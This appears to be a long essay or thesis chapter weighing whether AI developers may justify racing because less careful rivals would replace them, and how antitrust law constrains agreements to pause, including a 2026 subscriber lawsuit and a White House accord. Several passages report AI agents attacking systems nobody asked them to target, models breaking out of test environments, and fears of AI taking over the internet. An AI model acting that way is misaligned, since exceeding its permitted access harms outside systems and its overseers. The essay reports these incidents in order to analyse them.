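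The formula also leaves out the main benefit that Amodei claims for Anthropic. He says that its research and example make other companies more careful, through the race to the top, so that the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. If a developer's presence lowers the risk of a rival's lead by *b*, taking part helps when

*s*(*d* − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*b* > *a*.

In the first example, lowering the rivals' risk by half a point adds 0.35 points to the benefit, bringing it to 1.55 points, just above the 1.5 points of harm from the faster race. A developer's influence on others could therefore determine whether the benefit outweighs the harm, and so could a modest mistake in estimating that influence.

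### When every developer adds its own risk

The formula assumes that only the leader's system matters. That could be right if the first company to build superintelligence could prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, but the assumption fits many other dangers poorly. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, even if a more careful company leads the market.

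Suppose three developers each have an independent 3 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 8.7 percent. If a fourth joins with a risk of only 1 percent, the total rises to about 9.6 percent. The newcomer is safer than each of the others, but it still increases the danger to the public because it has not replaced any of them.

In this situation, the newcomer can help only by making the others less dangerous. If its published safety methods lowered each rival's risk from 3 to 2.5 percent, the total would fall to about 8.2 percent, even including its own risk. It could also lower the total by winning so many customers that a careless rival gave up its most dangerous work.

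Anthropic says in its policy that the overall risk depends on what many developers do, not just one. Anthropic is right that the world would not be safe if it paused alone. But if each developer adds a separate risk, Anthropic's model adds one too, and other companies' carelessness does not cancel that risk.

### Whether a rival would really take its place

The first premise is most plausible when there is one job and another person ready to do it, as in George's case. An AI company that withdrew would leave behind customers, investors and researchers, and its rivals might not replace all of its work. Some investors would put their money into something other than AI. Some researchers would move to rivals and speed them up, but safety researchers who moved could also make those rivals more careful.

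In the main scenario of Li Gan's model of racing developers, a third developer adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If that developer were perfectly safe whenever it led, and had a one-in-three chance of leading, its care would lower the risk by about 18 points, less than the 22 it added by making the race faster. Gan did not set out to test the replacement argument, but in a race where speed causes most of the danger, even a perfectly safe developer might do better to stay out.

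The argument that one more developer hardly changes the speed of an already crowded race may hold for a small company that is far behind. It is less plausible for a leading one, and Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A company that claims enough influence to make its rivals safer also cannot easily deny that it can make them hurry.

### Every developer thinks it is the careful one

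Suppose four developers each believe that the risk would be 6 percent if they led the race and 10 percent if any rival did. At most one of them can be right. If the risk is actually 8 percent whoever leads, none of them makes the public safer by leading, and each adds danger by speeding up the others. All four might stay in the race for the public's sake, although the public would prefer that they all slowed down.

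A developer that slightly underestimates its own risk can wrongly conclude that taking part makes the race safer. In the first example, a developer that put its own risk at 2 percent would think that taking part lowered the total risk by 0.9 percentage points. If its real risk were 6 percent, taking part would raise the total by 0.3 points. The people making the estimate stand to become rich if the company stays in the race, which gives them a reason to believe the lower figure.

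Some companies really are more careful than others, so a company's belief that it is more careful can be true even if its rivals believe the same about themselves. But the company needs confirmation from people who do not profit from the answer. Anthropic's policy partly provides this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. However, the policy requires an outside review only when the model is highly capable and the public version of the report omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund conclude that the system still relies largely on the company's own reporting.

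Outside evaluators would also have to compare companies, which METR tried to avoid in its pilot assessment. A developer makes this kind of comparison when it says a less careful firm would replace it.

A company can also become less careful over time. A careful developer tests longer, publishes more or holds back models that others would release. If it drops these practices one by one to keep up with competitors, it may still think of itself as careful long after the difference between *d* and *c* has disappeared.

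### Whether any risk is acceptable if someone else is worse

The third premise seems to permit almost anything if the rivals are bad enough. Suppose a rival's lead would carry a 50 percent risk of disaster and the developer's own lead 40 percent. If the developer has a 30 percent chance of leading, and its taking part adds 1.5 points of risk by speeding up the race, the total risk falls from 50 to 48.5 percent. The argument therefore supports building a system with a 40 percent chance of disaster. It supports this more strongly than it supported building one with a 6 percent chance, because the gap between the developer and its rivals is wider.

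The best defence of the premise appeals to the interests of the endangered public. If the figures are correct, everyone is slightly safer with the developer in the race, so it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone should object. This makes the replacement argument stronger than the argument that the duty has lapsed, under which the public gets nothing in return for the extra danger.

But people facing a 48.5 percent risk would want it much lower, and the developer might achieve that by stopping, saying publicly why, and so persuading governments to halt the race. Taking part lowers the risk by only 1.5 points, from 50 percent to 48.5. If a halt would remove the danger, stopping is better than carrying on whenever it has more than a 3 percent chance of bringing one about, since 3 percent of 50 points is 1.5 points. When the rivals' risk is 10 percent and taking part lowers it to 9, the chance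 would have to be more than 10 percent. A small chance of stopping everyone is therefore more valuable when the race is more dangerous.

Defenders could answer that a company can also campaign for a halt while it stays in the race, and that governments may listen more closely to a leader. If so, the calculation should count only the additional chance of a halt that the company creates by stopping. Nobody knows how large that chance is, but it probably grows as the evidence of danger becomes clearer, because a company that gives up billions of dollars in response to clear evidence is hard to dismiss as alarmist.

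Williams's objection also has more force at this level of risk. Under the argument, the more reckless the other companies are, the more their conduct determines what the careful one may do. A developer could avoid this by setting a maximum risk that it will not exceed, whatever its rivals do, even if it believes that exceeding it would make the public slightly safer. This limit would sometimes rule out what the formula recommends, but it would also protect the public from a developer that had misjudged the formula's inputs, which is the more likely mistake for a company that wants to continue.

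### What a developer should have to show

A developer that relies on the replacement argument asks people to accept one danger to avoid a greater one. It should therefore publish its reasons for thinking that a rival would replace it, that the rival would be less careful, and that its own presence does not speed up the race too much. A rough numerical range for each of these claims would let outsiders see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

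Anthropic's policy requires some of this. If the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must describe those rivals' capabilities and safeguards in its report, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also admit when its own models are dangerous in absolute terms. But none of these items expressly covers how much the company's own progress makes its rivals hurry. A report could include all of them and still leave out *a*, the quantity that reversed the result in the first example.

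The developer should also say in advance when it would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is very hard to meet, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met. It also doesn't cover the more likely case in which safe AI is possible but Anthropic's part in the race is making things worse. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

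A more useful stopping point would be one that outsiders could check. For example, a developer could commit to stopping the training of more capable models if independent evaluators found its safeguards no better than its nearest rival's, or could not confirm that its risk was below a published limit. It could still sell its existing models and continue its safety research. If it would keep training more capable models even after the evaluators found it no more careful than the rival it feared, the danger of being replaced by a less careful firm cannot be its real reason for continuing.

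## Whether rivals may agree to slow down, and what antitrust law says

A developer that fears losing its place to a less careful rival would have much less to fear if all the developers slowed down together. The obvious way to do this is to agree on a pace and have someone check that they all keep to it. But in most industries, people would be outraged if the leading companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. In the United States, such an agreement may also be illegal.

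### Why the law forbids rivals to cooperate

If the two bakeries in the earlier price war agreed to go back to selling 100 loaves a day at $5, they would gain $140 a day and their customers would lose about $260. The agreement would solve what Heath calls the competitors' collective action problem, but antitrust law forbids it because everyone else benefits from the price war.

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court will condemn them without considering why the companies made them. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually in this group, because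 the Supreme Court considers them very likely to harm competition. A pact to stop developing and releasing AI models closely resembles a limit on output.

Companies can nearly always think of an excuse, which is a reason to refuse to hear any, though that may seem harsh. The bakeries might say that overworked bakers start fires, so baking fewer loaves would make the neighbours safer. That might be true, but the bakeries would earn an extra $140 a day if people believed it, and neither the neighbours nor the customers would have a say in how many loaves were safe.

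### The engineers who would not name a price

The Supreme Court considered a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge could not compare prices from three firms. When the government sued, the society argued that the ban protected the public. It said an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would have to save money, perhaps by spending less time on the design, which would put the people crossing the bridge at risk.

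The society's argument is close to the argument for slowing down AI, since in both cases a competitor can win business by taking less care and strangers may get hurt. The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally leads to better goods and services as well as lower prices, so the Court did not need to decide whether price competition makes engineering less safe. If engineering was an exception, the society had to persuade Congress to make it rather than make it itself.

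The society's ban was also a poor way to make bridges safe. It ended price competition, even for simple jobs and experienced clients, but did not stop anyone from designing a bad bridge. Requiring every bridge to hold twice its expected load would have protected the people crossing it and still let engineers compete on price.

AI developers could reply that a limit on pace is different because it restricts the thing that creates the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them than to the engineers, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not party to any transaction. However, the Court rejected the engineers' defence mainly because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous, and this applies to AI companies too. Even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court. If it lost, it would have to pay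 customers three times what the agreement had cost them. State governments could also sue, even if federal officials had no objection.

### How the design of a pause changes the legal risk

Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

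| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops the others |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
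| A law requires the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would give each company confidence that the others would comply, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A promise vague enough to be legally safe is unlikely to persuade a rival to give up its lead.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety, though many wanted the government to explain what it would allow. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Another doubted that the Supreme Court's decision in *National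 Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) allows safety to be weighed against lost competition, and feared that officials who accepted safety as a justification would soon have to consider many others.

I think that second worry is less serious than a catastrophe, but it suggests that Congress is better suited than the courts to decide how much competition to give up for safety.

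### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Felstead contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Also in June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

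In July, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

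Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

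1. Developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models altogether. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic could let evaluators in without anyone's permission, but agreeing on a pace with rivals was legally harder. He therefore asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

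Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would start work without first getting an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

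Politicians disagreed about whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to change the law. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration thought the companies wanted to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

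### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

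The plaintiffs argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They have no secret emails or minutes of meetings. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for a law.

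The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that the companies agreed to slow down. Four executives can all say that slower progress would be good without promising each other anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Altman did make a fairly definite promise to admit evaluators, but admitting them does not necessarily delay a model.

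Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed. If they compared ways to detect deceptive models, their customers probably benefited, but if they discussed how long each would hold back its next model, they were much closer to limiting output. As far as public reports show, no court has ruled on the claims.

A company that wants to cooperate with its rivals legally ought to ask the government what it may do. But if the request for a waiver can be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the companies, their lawyers may tell them to say nothing, and the public will learn less about what they are planning.

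### The White House Accord and proposals for a law

On 29 September, Trump signed a safety agreement with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

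The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories left open whether to turn the measures into law later.

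The accord gives the companies a reason to meet, but a president's approval does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their plan to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the plan. AI companies that used their safety meetings to agree on release dates could be denied immunity for the same reason.

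In November, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem that had led him to ask for a waiver in September, and it would also bind companies that did not want to cooperate.

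### The case for letting rivals coordinate

Supporters of coordination can make the following argument:

1. The public would be safer if frontier developers advanced more slowly.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it will not slow down enough.
3. Some developers would slow down if they could verify that the others were doing so.
4. An agreement can achieve this without letting the companies raise prices or exclude newcomers.

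Therefore, the government should allow such an agreement unless it is willing to set the pace itself.

The subscribers dispute that companies need each other's help, and say an agreement lets companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". There is some evidence for their view, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and Anthropic delayed a model for six weeks without any binding agreement. But those were short delays or single releases, and they do not show that a company would accept falling a year behind. A company willing to wait six weeks alone might also wait much longer if its rivals were waiting too.

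Other critics argue that an agreement would protect the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He thinks the company is winning the race and is not worried enough to delay going public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they also propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

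A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still be good for everyone else. A trucking company that already inspects its brakes would gain from a law requiring inspections, because its rivals would have to pay for them too, but the law would still prevent crashes. Karpf's criticism is more serious when a rule imposes costs that aren't needed for safety. Suppose every AI company must spend $50 million a year on audits. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but one with $100 million would spend half. If the small company's models cannot do anything dangerous, the rule protects only its large competitors. Applying the audits only to models with dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this problem.

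Many critics object mainly to who would be in charge. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly wants developers' decisions to serve the public interest. Voters can remove a government that sets a bad pace, but most people have no say in what two chief executives agree to.

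This is a good reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, but a weaker reason to prefer having neither. The federal government has told the companies to police themselves, so for now the alternative to an agreement may be an unrestricted race. An agreement that officials supervise and that ends when Congress passes a law would answer some of the criticism. It would also need a fixed end date in case Congress never acts, because companies that like the agreement would otherwise have little reason to press for a law.

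An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers either. The best of them are only months behind, so they could take the lead during a long American slowdown. Amodei thinks rival governments could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder for them to agree on tests before release, and harder still to agree on limits to how fast AI improves itself. A modest American slowdown could begin without China, but a long one would probably need its cooperation.

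### Which terms would protect the public

The test for healthy competition also applies to an agreement to stop competing. The runners in *Chariots of Fire* kept to a limit on training that spared them effort but gave the audience slower races. An agreement not to take steroids also makes races slower, but it prevents serious injuries. An agreement between AI companies could contain both kinds of terms.

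| Term | Effect on the endangered public | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety tests | Developers find more dangers before release | Nobody gains a lead by skipping a test |
| Incident reports | Other developers can fix the same fault | Some embarrassment and loss of secrecy |
| A verified limit on pace | More time for safety work | Lower costs and less fear of losing the lead |
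| Minimum prices | No direct benefit | Higher profits |
| Dividing up customers | No benefit | Higher profits and less need to improve |
| Audits that newcomers cannot afford | Little benefit if their models are harmless | Fewer competitors |

A company might defend minimum prices by saying that it would spend the extra profit on safety. This is nearly the engineers' argument, and it has the same weakness. An agreement on prices doesn't require anyone to spend the money on safety tests. Companies that want more testing can agree on the tests instead.

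A limit on pace is the hardest term to judge, because it can help both the public and the companies. Suppose two developers agree to delay their next models by six months. Customers lose $20 billion in benefits, but the extra safety work lowers the expected loss from a disaster by $50 billion. The companies also save $5 billion by hurrying less. People outside the companies gain a net $30 billion, so this agreement passes the test that the bakeries' agreement failed.

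Now suppose the companies choose a two-year delay. Customers lose $80 billion, but most of the useful safety work takes place in the first six months, so the expected loss from a disaster falls by only $60 billion. The longer delay saves the companies $20 billion but leaves everyone else $20 billion worse off.

The companies could also set the limit too high, since most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Independent evaluators can check whether companies keep to a limit, but someone who represents customers and the endangered public should set it.

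### What one developer owes in the meantime

Until a law sets the pace of development, a developer can at least campaign for one, and antitrust law is no excuse for staying silent. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together for laws, even laws that would reduce competition. Supporting regulation in general is easy, so the public should look at which bills a company supports. A company that backs only the rules it already follows may just want to burden its rivals. Its support is more convincing if the law would force it to make expensive changes.

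A developer should also disclose the dangers it finds. It may be the only organisation that knows its model has tried to break out of a test, and legislators cannot respond to a danger they don't know about. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have since disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures help even a rival that has no interest in slowing down, because its own models may have the same fault.

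A promise to hold back if rivals do is more awkward. It could give them the confidence to hold back, but the subscribers' lawyers might call it an offer. A developer can reduce this risk by making the promise to the public and tying it to what independent evaluators report. For example, it could say that it will test every new model for three months unless evaluators find that a rival has released a comparable one after less testing. It should not negotiate the three-month period with the rival. Anthropic's scaling policy already includes published commitments that depend on rivals' safeguards.

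Even that promise needs a minimum, because a rival's two-week test does not release the developer from whatever testing its own model needs.

Outside checks make these promises more believable, provided the evaluators can stay independent. Karpf doubts that they can without government enforcement. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who work beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. A developer could partly answer this objection by paying into a fund it does not control, which would pay evaluators well and bar them from working for the developer for several years. But the developer could still stop paying, so voluntary checks cannot fully replace compulsory ones.

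### Whether asking for a law is enough

Someone who campaigns for higher taxes need not send the government extra money in the meantime, because one person's payment would hardly improve public services. But a trucking company that campaigns for compulsory brake inspections should repair its own brakes before the law passes, because they could kill someone in the meantime and it can fix them without anyone else's help.

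A frontier developer resembles both the taxpayer and the trucking company. It cannot slow the industry by itself, so campaigning for a common rule may be the most useful thing it can do about the general pace. But it can decide whether to finish testing its own model, and a model released after two weeks of testing is no safer because its developer has asked Congress to require three months.

Even if the developer's campaign would prevent more harm than its tests, it can do both, which would leave the public safer than doing only one. Suppose the developer's support makes a law 2 percentage points more likely to pass, and the law would lower the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same amount that skipping the safety work raised it in the earlier example.

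The company could answer that politicians listen only to companies at the frontier, so it would lose influence by waiting. This is a version of the replacement argument and needs the same kind of evidence. The company would have to show that a three-month delay would make legislators stop listening, and that its lost influence would matter more than the danger from its model. Legislators might take it more seriously, because it would have given up money to follow the rule it was asking them to pass.

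Lobbying can still affect how much we should blame a company that gives in to competitive pressure, since Heath would excuse the company only if it had lobbied for rules against the wrongdoing. Even then, the company owes the public a safe model.
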